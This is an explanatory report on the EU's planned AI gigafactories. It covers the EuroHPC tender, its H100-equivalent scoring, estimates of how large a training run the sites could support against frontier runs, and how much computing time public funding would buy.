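# EU AI gigafactories and the use of public computing power for frontier commercial training

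## What are AI gigafactories, and what did Europe's public computing look like before them?

An AI gigafactory is a very large AI data centre that a privately led consortium builds and runs, and in which the European Union and some of its member states buy part of the computing time. The term comes from EU policy and has been defined in EU law since January 2026. No gigafactory exists yet. On 30 July 2026, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the EU body that funds public supercomputers, opened a tender for up to seven of them (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), but it had not selected any by early December.

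AI gigafactories differ from the EU's earlier public computing, which consisted mostly of supercomputers that governments bought for researchers to share.

### Chips, training and shared machines

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in a neural network. The design grew out of graphics processors, so official documents often call these chips "GPUs". A common reference point is the H100, which the American company NVIDIA released in 2022. EuroHPC measures gigafactories in H100-equivalents, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by a performance score in which an H100 counts as 1. The H100 is only a unit of measurement here. In its *Tender Specifications* (2026), EuroHPC JU says it expects bidders to install the newest chips on the market.

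AI chips are mainly used for training and inference. In training, a model processes enormous amounts of data while software adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need a very fast network between them because they constantly exchange results. In inference, the finished model computes answers to users' questions. Each request is small, so an operator can spread requests over many machines. The same chips can usually do either job, and their owner can switch them between the two.

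The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is roughly the number of chips, times the speed each one actually reaches, times the length of the run. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI training, but it reaches only part of that speed in practice. A thousand chips running for a hundred days give about the same total as ten thousand running for ten days. Supercomputer rankings are based on operations per second, measured at the high precision that physical simulations need. A machine's ranking is therefore a poor direct measure of how large a model it could train.

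Scientists usually share supercomputers. Each research project gets an allocation of computing hours, and its members submit jobs that specify a program to run, the number of servers it needs and a time limit. Scheduling software queues each job with everyone else's, starts it when enough servers are free and deducts the hours from the project's allocation. This works well for hundreds of projects of moderate size, but badly for a training run that needs most of the machine for three months, because the operator would have to shut out the other users or keep stopping the run and restarting it from saved copies. A commercial cloud customer can instead rent a block of chips and keep it for the length of the contract. EuroHPC wants gigafactories to offer this kind of cloud service to many customers at once.

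### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

EuroHPC dates from 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its governing board brings together the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders. Some participating states are outside the EU, including Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The EU contributes up to about €4.1 billion from three of its funding programmes, and the participating states at least match that amount.

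The money has gone mainly into supercomputers. The largest in operation, JUPITER in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, although the July press release on the tender already listed it among twelve deployed systems.

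*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) reworded Article 16(1) of the law governing EuroHPC, which sets out what its supercomputers are for. They are open to public and private users, but apart from a category of industrial-grade machines, they must "primarily" serve publicly funded research and innovation, the work of public bodies, and innovation projects at small firms, start-ups and scale-ups. So these machines were never purely academic. A start-up training a model to sell would fit the clause, but a large company doing the same would not, although the word "primarily" leaves some room.

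Small companies became more important to EuroHPC in 2024, when the Commission proposed AI Factories in a package of AI innovation measures. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training courses and staff who help users get their software running. EuroHPC chose seven consortia after a first call that closed in November 2024, and six more in March 2025. There are now 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", support centres that use an AI Factory's machine remotely. EuroHPC JU advertises the computing power and support as free for start-ups and small firms on the web page *AI Factories*.

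The Commission set out its reasoning in April 2025 in the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). The plan promised new ways to access the machines, with little paperwork and priority for start-ups, small firms and selected EU-funded research projects. It also said that the best AI Factory machines had up to 25,000 advanced AI processors and played an "essential role" in training the current generation of AI models. Nine months later, the Council described the same class of machine in much more modest terms.

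### From InvestAI to the tender

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced the gigafactory plan at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. It was part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. In a notice published that day, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the Commission promised four sites with around 100,000 latest-generation chips each, about four times as many as in the AI Factories then being set up.

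Von der Leyen called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and said it would serve all of Europe's scientists and companies. This was an odd comparison, because governments own and fund CERN, which exists for basic research, while the Commission was announcing a public-private partnership in which private investors would provide much of the money. Still, the comparison helps explain why people might think of a gigafactory as a bigger research supercomputer.

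The Action Plan of 9 April 2025 raised the ambition slightly, to up to five sites with more than 100,000 processors each, for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. On the same day, the Commission invited companies and investors to express interest in building one. By the 20 June deadline, it had received 76 responses proposing 60 sites in 16 member states (*Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025).

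That count is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. The responses were not formal applications and bound nobody. Together the respondents expected to buy at least three million chips, which sounds enormous but comes to only about 40,000 per response, well below the size the Commission had in mind. It is also a count of people who wanted to build data centres, and it tells us little about who would pay to use them. (The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*, a later web page, gives 77 proposals and dates the InvestAI announcement to 9 February. The notices from the time have 76 and 11 February.)

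The Commission meant to follow up with a formal call in the last quarter of 2025, but EuroHPC did not yet have the legal power to support such sites. The Council gave it that power in Regulation 2026/150, which was adopted on 16 January 2026 and entered into force on 20 January. The regulation adds Article 12b, on gigafactories, to EuroHPC's founding law. In answers written before the tender, EuroHPC JU expected to publish the call in "February 2026 or later", but the call came out at the end of July. Eighteen member states had by then signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

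The tender has two lots. Lot 1 is for up to four medium-sized sites, which must eventually reach at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, and Lot 2 is for three larger ones, which must reach at least 100,000. The number of sites has grown from four to as many as seven since the Paris summit. In February 2025 the Commission promised 100,000 chips of the latest generation, but the tender's minimums are in equivalents of the H100, a chip from 2022, so a consortium that buys newer, faster chips can meet the same figure with fewer of them.

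Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU first extended the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November, it extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, and kept 3 December for Lot 2. EuroHPC JU explained on the tender's web page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), that member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures and commit their money. It did not change the content of the call documents. In July, EuroHPC JU had planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites operating within 18 months of selection. With Lot 1 bids now due in February, selecting winners in early 2027 looks tight for the medium-sized sites.

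### Middle-range models and frontier models

The Council explained why the EU needed a new category of site, rather than a bigger AI Factory, in the recitals of Regulation 2026/150, the non-binding opening paragraphs that set out the law's purpose. It said the most advanced AI Factories had processors "capable of developing mainly middle-range AI models" (recital 4). It expected the "next generation of frontier AI models" to need sites with at least three to four times as many top-end processors as the strongest AI Factories had at the time (recital 6).

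The tender's minimum sizes follow from that ratio. EuroHPC JU took JUPITER as the most powerful AI Factory and estimated its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000, close to the tender's minimums of 75,000 and 100,000.

The recitals are strong evidence of what gigafactories were for, because the EU's own legislators wrote in them that research-oriented supercomputers were too small for frontier models and that gigafactories were meant to fill the gap. They are much weaker as a technical boundary. The Council put neither "middle-range" nor "frontier" among the definitions it added to the law. Recital 6 is a forecast, and the size of the largest training runs has changed since the Council made it. The word "mainly" in recital 4 also implies that an AI Factory might sometimes do more. Whether 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough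 for a frontier model has to be calculated rather than read from the recitals.

Article 2(3c) legally defines an AI gigafactory as a "state-of-the-art large-scale facility" that can handle very large AI models "from development to large-scale inference". It must have computing capacity suited to AI, a data centre with ample storage and networking, secure cloud access for users, specialised support services, and sustainable energy and water systems. The definition does not specify a number of chips.

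The word "research" does not appear in the definition either. The regulation does list researchers elsewhere among the intended users, along with entrepreneurs, industry and the public sector. EuroHPC's press release on the tender describes the sites as "led by industry" and names large-scale frontier training first among the services they should make possible. The tender documents go further and call for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", a phrase that the European digital-policy organisation Open Future highlights in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

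An agreement that limited frontier training would need a way to decide which computing sites inspectors should watch closely, since they could not watch every machine. A common presumption is that inspectors can leave public research machines more or less alone. These machines count as low-risk research compute, meaning capacity that its users cannot, or probably will not, use for frontier training. The presumption is sensible for a typical university machine, which is fairly small and has users who belong to named projects and wait in a queue.

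A gigafactory would outwardly resemble such a machine in some ways. Public bodies would pay for part of it, some researchers would use it, and the agency that funds Europe's research supercomputers is running the tender. But the EU is backing these sites so that someone in Europe can train frontier models, and private companies will run them and sell most of the computing power. An inspector would have to decide whether to treat such a site as public research compute or as a frontier data centre with a public customer.

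## How large is a gigafactory, and could it train a frontier model?

A gigafactory of the minimum size could train a very large model, but probably not a frontier one. If the operator gave the whole site to one customer for 90 days, the training run would use roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate, which dates from 2025, used more than that, and outsiders think the leading companies used several times more in 2026.

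### The tender's minimums

EuroHPC JU divided each lot into two phases. Phase 1 is the initial size, which a consortium must have running within 18 months of signing its contract. Phase 2 is the full size and depends on money from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which was still under negotiation when the call opened. Once that money is available, the consortium has up to 12 months to install the remaining chips.

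| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 minimum, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 1 power (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Phase 2 minimum, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum power | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Size that earns full marks, Phase 1 / Phase 2 | 50,000 / 100,000 | 70,000 / 200,000 |

A Lot 1 site could open at about the size of JUPITER, the existing European computer that the tender uses as its reference machine. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

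Consortia may build more than the minimum and earn a higher score for doing so. A Lot 2 bid that offers the minimum in both phases earns 10 of the 50 points for scale, while a bid with 70,000 and then 200,000 H100-equivalents earns all 50. After weighting, the difference is worth 10 points out of 100 in the final ranking. But the cap on EU funding doesn't rise with the size of the site, so a consortium would have to find other customers for the extra chips.

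### What an H100-equivalent measures

Under the tender's performance scores, each GB300 chip in NVIDIA's 72-chip NVL72 rack counts as 4.55 H100s, and each chip in the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 counts as 7.26. A consortium can therefore reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 22,000 GB300 chips or 13,800 Vera Rubin chips.

This is fewer than JUPITER has now, because JUPITER's chips are from the H100's generation and each counts as roughly one H100. It is also far fewer than the 100,000 latest-generation chips that the Commission promised in February 2025. In March 2026, EuroHPC JU's slides *High-Performance Computing* (2026) still described a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced processors.

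Measuring performance rather than counting chips is sensible, but a GB300 does not train a model 4.55 times as fast as an H100.

Annex 6 of the tender sets out how the scores work. AI chips can calculate with numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. For each format, the method combines C, the chip's speed of calculation, with M, the speed that its memory could support:

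P = 1 / (1/C + 1/M)

A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory therefore gets only limited credit for its arithmetic. The method then averages across the formats, weighting 32-bit at 5%, 16-bit at 35%, 8-bit at 37.5% and 4-bit at 22.5%, and divides the result by the H100's result, which EuroHPC JU fixes at 501.08.

The 4-bit share makes the score a poor guide to training. Developers have mostly trained large models in 16-bit and, more recently, 8-bit numbers, and use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference. The H100 has no 4-bit hardware, so unlike newer chips it scores zero on more than a fifth of the index. The GB300 improves on its predecessor, the GB200, in 4-bit speed and memory but has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, according to *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. EuroHPC JU scores the GB300 about a third higher than the GB200, at 4.55 against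 3.44.

The GB300's official score of 4.55 is odd even by the tender's own method. With NVIDIA's published speeds, the Annex 6 formula gives almost exactly the official scores for the H100 and the GB200, but only about 2.85 for the GB300. The GB300's result is this low partly because NVIDIA removed most of the chip's capacity for 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, which has almost a fifth of the weight in the formula. EuroHPC JU does not publish the inputs behind its scores, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear. It calls the scores indicative and the method binding, so evaluators might still correct the figure. If they corrected it to 2.85, a consortium would need about 35,000 GB300 chips to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents.

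### How much training a full site could do

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A common assumption for a large, well-run job is 40%. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s), and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. For 100,000 real H100s, this gives:

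100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The same site would take about three days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. A site with 40,000 H100s would need about a week.

A consortium is much more likely to buy newer chips, so the calculation should use their real speed rather than their score. NVIDIA lists 360,000 TFLOP/s of 16-bit computing for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, or 5,000 per chip. That figure assumes the chip skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, a shortcut developers rarely use in large training runs. Without the shortcut, each chip runs at 2,500 TFLOP/s, a figure the cloud company Verda also reports. A GB300 is then about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and 22,000 of them would do 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a little over half of what 100,000 real H100s would do.

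| Tender size, H100-equivalents | 90 days with real H100s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | GB300 chips needed | 90 days with GB300s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 12 days | 5,500 | 0.4 × 10²⁶ | 21 days |
| 40,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 7 days | 8,800 | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 days |
| 75,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 days | 16,500 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 7 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 22,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 days |

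These figures are for 16-bit training. Both chips are twice as fast in 8-bit, so 22,000 GB300 chips would reach 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilisation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* thinks 8-bit is now probably the main format for pretraining frontier models (the first and usually largest stage of training), partly because NVIDIA made 8-bit computing much faster relative to 16-bit in its Rubin chips. A site full of Vera Rubin chips might therefore come closer to the performance its score implies than one full of GB300s, at least for developers who train in 8-bit.

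The calculation also assumes that one customer has every chip for three months. But public bodies will have bought part of the computing time, and the operator will probably have several other customers. A run on half the chips would take twice as long or complete half as much computation.

The power requirement suggests, however, that the site might be much bigger than the minimum. SemiAnalysis puts a GB300's rated power at 1,400 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together needed another 1,400 watts per chip, 22,000 chips would use about 62 MW, well under half of the 150 MW that Lot 2 requires. On the same assumption, 150 MW would power about 54,000 GB300s, which could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training, or 8 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit.

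A reasonable guess is that a generous Lot 2 bid could include 54,000 chips, but this estimate is uncertain. EuroHPC JU's March slides gave 100–250 MW for a site with more than 100,000 processors, so the 150 MW may be left over from a plan with more chips. The tender also lets a bidder justify a lower figure.

### Comparison with the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This run was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The leading companies rarely publish such figures, so there may well be larger runs that Epoch AI has not been able to estimate.

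Outsiders have made rougher guesses about newer models. The same LessWrong commenter estimated about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, using the method above. A developer with 300 MW, enough for about 200,000 H100s, would use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by training for three months in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same total for the frontier models of 2026 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. Neither estimate is based on company disclosures about the training runs. Both are consistent with the longer trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

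The fairest comparison assumes 8-bit training on both sides. A minimum-size Lot 2 site with 22,000 GB300s could then do about a quarter of the computation in the estimated 2026 run in 90 days, and a site with 54,000 could do almost two thirds. In six months, the larger site would exceed the whole run. So if one of these sites existed today and one developer had all of it, the site would be close to the frontier at best.

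But construction will not start until 2027, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. A site has 18 months after signature to open, so it could open in late 2028 and still be on time. A Lot 2 site that opened then with 8,800 GB300s could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training, which is less than a hundredth of the estimate for 2028. A site would probably reach full size in 2029 or later, and even 54,000 GB300s would then do less than a twentieth of the 2028 estimate in 90 days. By that time a consortium would probably be installing faster chips than the GB300, but the tender would require fewer of them because each chip would have a higher score. Faster chips would therefore help only if the consortium bought more than the minimum.

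A comparison of whole data centres gives a similar result. Epoch AI also measures sites in H100-equivalents, but its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by 8-bit speed alone, so 22,000 GB300s count as about 56,000 H100-equivalents rather than 100,000.

The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 27 times the Lot 2 minimum after converting to the same units, or 15 times without the conversion. In Epoch AI's data, the largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028, before any gigafactory is likely to open.

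The gap in electrical power is smaller but still large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites at about 1,037, 946 and 824 MW, compared with the 150 MW required for Lot 2. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, but errors of that size would still leave a large gap. OpenAI says it had 600 MW in total at the end of 2024, four times what one large gigafactory must have several years later. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia is closer in size to a gigafactory, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

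A much larger project is also under way inside the EU. Epoch AI expects the Sines data centre in Portugal, where the cloud company Nscale provides chips for Microsoft, to grow from 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 by September 2027. If it does, the gigafactories will not be the largest AI sites in the EU when they open.

Companies do not usually devote a whole data centre to one training run, as Epoch AI points out, so comparing sites probably makes gigafactories look further behind than they are. The LessWrong commenter's estimate of 300 MW for a frontier run is only twice the Lot 2 minimum, but it is for 2026. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

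The Council expected that three to four times the capacity of the best AI Factory would be enough for the next generation of frontier models, which therefore looks out of date. A gigafactory of the minimum size would be well behind the frontier when it opened, and would probably still be behind at full size. A consortium could reach the frontier only by building several times more than the tender requires. The rules allow this, but public funding does not cover the extra capacity.

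A training run can be behind the frontier and still be large. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024, took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and 22,000 GB300s could match that in just over a week. If an agreement set its limit at a fixed number of FLOP, rather than relative to the current leaders, a gigafactory's largest possible run could easily exceed it.

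### Projects with several sites

A consortium may spread a gigafactory over several sites in one or more countries. One site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, but a Lot 2 project can count the others towards the 100,000 it needs. For example, EuroHPC JU says a project with 75,000 in one member state and 50,000 in another would qualify as a large gigafactory.

A gigafactory split between distant sites may not be able to train a model as one machine. Inside a GB300 rack, NVIDIA's links can move 130 terabytes a second among the 72 chips. A fibre connection between two cities normally carries a tiny fraction of that. Distance also adds delay. Light takes about five thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges between sites, each of which can hold up the chips at both ends.

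Developers can work around this by having each site train its own copy of the model and combine results with the other sites less often, although this can make the training less efficient. Training across buildings and campuses is a growing focus for the industry, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, which describes Google's clusters of sites around Omaha and Columbus. Epoch AI also expects that developers might spread training runs over more clusters if they can no longer make the runs longer. But Google plans its own sites, networks and software together, while a gigafactory consortium might have partners and power supplies in different countries.

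EuroHPC JU requires the sites to work as an "integrated technical entity" under one management, but it does not require them to run a single training job together. A smaller site in another country must have very fast fibre links to the main one if it is to sell computing time to the EU. The tender suggests using the smaller site for backup, workload balancing and specialised processing, none of which requires the two sites to train one model together.

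The advertised size of a project with several sites can be a misleading guide to its largest possible training run. When EuroHPC JU scores a bid, it adds up the chips at all publicly funded sites that are large enough to count as gigafactories on their own. In its example, sites with 100,000 and 150,000 chips count as 250,000. It is safer to estimate the largest run from the biggest single site, and to add the others only if the consortium has built the network and software to train across them. For a Lot 2 project with 75,000 H100-equivalents at its main site, this gives about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training on GB300s, instead of 1.7 × 10²⁶ for all its sites combined.

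The same caution applies to the American sites in the comparison, though less strongly. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

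## Who pays for a gigafactory, and how much computing time does the public get?

The consortium pays for a gigafactory up front, and the EU and its member states pay later for computing time. In the first phase of a large site, they would probably get around a tenth of the site's computing time. Their share could range from under 5% to over 20%, depending mainly on the price per hour and the cost of the equipment. The consortium would have to sell the rest to other customers.

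### How the purchase works

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion in investment. The consortium must raise this money and cover running costs, such as electricity and staff. The public bodies act only as an anchor customer, a large buyer that commits to a block of computing time before the site exists. As Open Future explains, this guarantees part of the consortium's future revenue, which should make it easier to borrow.

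A winning consortium signs a framework contract and a first purchase contract with EuroHPC JU, which signs for both the EU and the states. The public bodies start paying once the consortium has built the site and a technical audit confirms that it is ready. They pay in instalments for five years and receive computing time in return. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides from June, also made all public money conditional on acceptance of the site. If a consortium ran out of money halfway through construction, the public would therefore lose time but no money.

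In Phase 1, the EU pays a fixed sum or 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, whichever is lower. The equipment includes chips, storage, networking, racks with their own cooling and power supplies, and the software that runs it all. It does not include the land, the building or electricity. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, so together they normally pay up to 34% of the equipment cost. A state may buy extra computing time if it follows the EU's state aid rules.

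Several states can share the matching payment. For example, one state could pay €120 million and another €80 million for a Lot 2 site. Some of this "national" money may also come from the EU, because the Council of the EU allows states to use their allocations from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund and its regional funds.

A bid can fail for lack of national money, because EuroHPC JU will not award a contract unless the host country has firmly committed its share for Phase 1. If a country has enough for only one gigafactory, the highest-ranked bid on its territory gets the money and a second bid there loses, however well it scores. This helps explain why EuroHPC JU gave states more time in Lot 1.

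Each country that wants to host a site also had to choose a lot. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are backing Lot 1, while Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing Lot 2, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A Lot 2 project needs at least €200 million from states in Phase 1.

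### Buying time instead of owning chips

Article 12b of the EuroHPC Regulation also allows the EU to pay up to 17% of the equipment cost directly. EuroHPC JU would then own that share of the machine for at least five years. If it later transferred its share to the consortium, it would receive computing time worth the equipment's remaining value. EuroHPC JU said in written answers before the tender that it planned to let each bidder choose between part-ownership and a purchase, but the tender offers only the purchase.

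Buying computing time leaves most of the risk with the consortium. A part-owner pays up front and could lose money if the site opens late or not at all, while a customer pays only for a working service.

The public probably gets fewer hours if the EU and the states buy computing time than if they help pay for the equipment. Article 12b(13) makes access time proportional to what each public body contributes. If the EU and the states paid for 34% of the equipment, they could expect about 34% of the time, and the consortium would still pay for electricity and staff. As customers, they would pay a price for each hour that has to cover all of the consortium's costs.

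A purchase paid for over several years is also worth less to the consortium than the same sum up front. If the EU pays €200 million in five yearly instalments of €40 million, those instalments are worth about €152 million on opening day to a company whose capital costs 10% a year. EuroHPC JU originally planned to increase the payments to make up for this, but in the tender it applies the 17% limit to the purchase itself and does not mention an increase.

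The public bodies will therefore own none of the chips in a gigafactory. They will have a customer's contractual rights, and the Public Governance Body, a committee of the Commission and the funding states, will be able to veto certain changes and access agreements.

### How much money is available

The sums depend on the lot and the phase:

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
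| States, Phase 1 (at least) | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU, Phase 2 (up to) | €400 million | €800 million |
| States, Phase 2 | at least match the EU | at least match the EU |
| EU maximum per project | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| EU maximum for the whole lot | €2 billion | €3 billion |

Only the Phase 1 money is firm. The EU will provide €1 billion across all seven projects, and the states will provide at least as much. The contracts that winners sign will commit the EU only to this phase. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. Neither is assured, since that sum is about as much as the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC under the current budget.

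*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the €1 billion of firm EU money with the scheme's €30 billion headline figure. That figure seems to combine up to €10 billion of public money with the more than €20 billion that EuroHPC JU expects from private investors. Even with the states' matching payments, the firm public money is only about 7% of the €30 billion.

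The EU might not be able to spend the full €5 billion because its contribution is limited to 17% of computing equipment costs. A Lot 2 project would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment to qualify for €1 billion from the EU, but EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for a whole gigafactory, including the building, is €4–5 billion.

A site of the minimum size would fall far short. Suppose one GB300, with its share of servers, storage and networking, costs €60,000, though the real price could be quite different. The 22,000 chips needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would then cost about €1.3 billion, and the EU could pay about €220 million over both phases. Even 54,000 chips, roughly the number that 150 MW could power, would cost €3.2 billion and qualify for about €550 million. The larger site fits the €4–5 billion estimate much better, because it leaves €1–2 billion for the building and its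 power supply. This is another sign that EuroHPC JU had more chips in mind than its minimum requires.

### InvestAI and the European Investment Bank

The money in the tender is separate from the €20 billion gigafactory fund that the European Commission promised in February 2025 as part of InvestAI. EuroHPC JU mentions the "InvestAI Facility" and the European Investment Bank (EIB) Group, the EU's public lender and its investment arm, only as support that bidders may anticipate when they explain how they will fill a financing gap. The Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with the EIB on gigafactories in October 2025, but such a memorandum is usually a statement of intent rather than a commitment to lend to a particular project.

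It is unclear what has become of the €20 billion public fund. EuroHPC JU does not set aside any of it for the winners, and its press release on the tender does not mention it. The press release does give a figure of more than €20 billion, but this is the private investment EuroHPC JU expects across all the projects, and a reader comparing the two announcements could easily mistake it for the public fund.

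An EIB loan could still make a large difference to whether a consortium can afford to build, because loans from a public bank often attract other lenders. But it would not give the public more computing time, which depends only on contributions to the equipment or on purchases. The regulation also allows agreements between a consortium and InvestEU, the EU's investment programme. The EU could then be an investor in a gigafactory as well as a customer, with a bigger financial stake than its share of computing time suggests.

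### How many hours the money buys

Each bidder proposes hourly prices per chip, and the public bodies get as many hours as their money buys at those prices. The tender therefore does not fix how many hours the public will get.

EuroHPC JU sets the initial mix of computing time to be bought. In Lot 2, 60% of the hours give users direct access to the chips or a managed platform for developing models. The other 40% go to ready-made AI services, such as models the operator already runs, which are meant for public administrations and small firms. In Lot 1, the split is 50/50. Only the direct access and the development platform are of much use for training a model.

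In one of its scoring examples, EuroHPC JU uses a price of €2.50 an hour for access and development, and €3.50 for ready-made services. With Lot 2's 60/40 split, the average is €2.90. These are sample prices for an imaginary chip, so it is an assumption to treat €2.90 as the price of one H100-equivalent hour. If a Lot 2 project receives the full €400 million from the EU and the states in Phase 1, the calculation is:

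€400 million ÷ €2.90 ≈ 138 million hours

138 million hours ÷ 43,800 hours in five years ≈ 3,150 H100-equivalents

3,150 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 8%

The public would then have the equivalent of 3,150 H100s running day and night for five years, out of a minimum of 40,000 on the site. The share is very sensitive to the price:

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Hours bought | H100-equivalents running continuously | Share of a 40,000 site |
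|---|---|---|---|
| €2.90 | 138 million | 3,150 | 8% |
| €2.00 | 200 million | 4,570 | 11% |
| €1.00 | 400 million | 9,130 | 23% |
| €0.67 | 597 million | 13,600 | 34% |

The real price will probably be well below €2.90 per H100-equivalent hour. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to offer large discounts in return for a five-year commitment. A GB300 counts as 4.55 H100-equivalents, so an hour on one would cost about €13 at the €2.90 rate, or €4.55 at a rate of €1. The lower rate seems more realistic for such a large buyer.

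The table also helps explain why paying 34% of the equipment cost does not buy 34% of the capacity. To qualify for the full €200 million from the EU, a consortium has to spend at least €1.18 billion on equipment, and the €400 million of public money is 34% of that. But if the consortium sold every hour for five years at €2.90, it would earn about €5.1 billion, so €400 million would buy only 8% of the hours. The consortium has to earn much more than the equipment cost because it also pays for the building, electricity, staff and interest, and some hours will go unsold. At €0.67 an hour, the public would get 34% of the hours, but the consortium's total earnings would only just cover the equipment.

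The 17% limit could reduce the share further. A site that opened with the minimum of 8,800 GB300s would qualify for the EU's full €200 million only if each chip and its supporting equipment cost about €134,000. At the assumed €60,000, the total would be €528 million, and the EU and the states would together pay at most €180 million. That would buy about 10% of the site's time at €1 an hour, or 3.5% at €2.90. Building a bigger site would not increase the percentage, because public money would rise only in proportion to the number of chips, and only until the EU's payment reached €200 million. These figures assume that the Phase 1 limit counts only the equipment installed in Phase 1, which is unclear from the tender.

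The EU and the states divide the public share in proportion to what they pay. If they pay equal amounts, the EU's part, called Union access time, would be about 4% of the site's computing time in the €2.90 example and 11% at €1.

A small average share could still allow a large training run. EuroHPC JU asks the consortium to make its best efforts to supply chips in one block when the public bodies have an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large foundation model. At €2.90 an hour, the public would get about 28 million chip-hours a year, including almost 17 million suitable for training. If the operator supplied all 17 million at once, they would fill the whole 40,000-chip site for 17 days. A site of that size with GB300s would need about 13 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator might well be unable to clear the site for that long, because other customers will have contracts too. But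 even at the higher price, the public share is big enough to matter for an agreement on frontier training.

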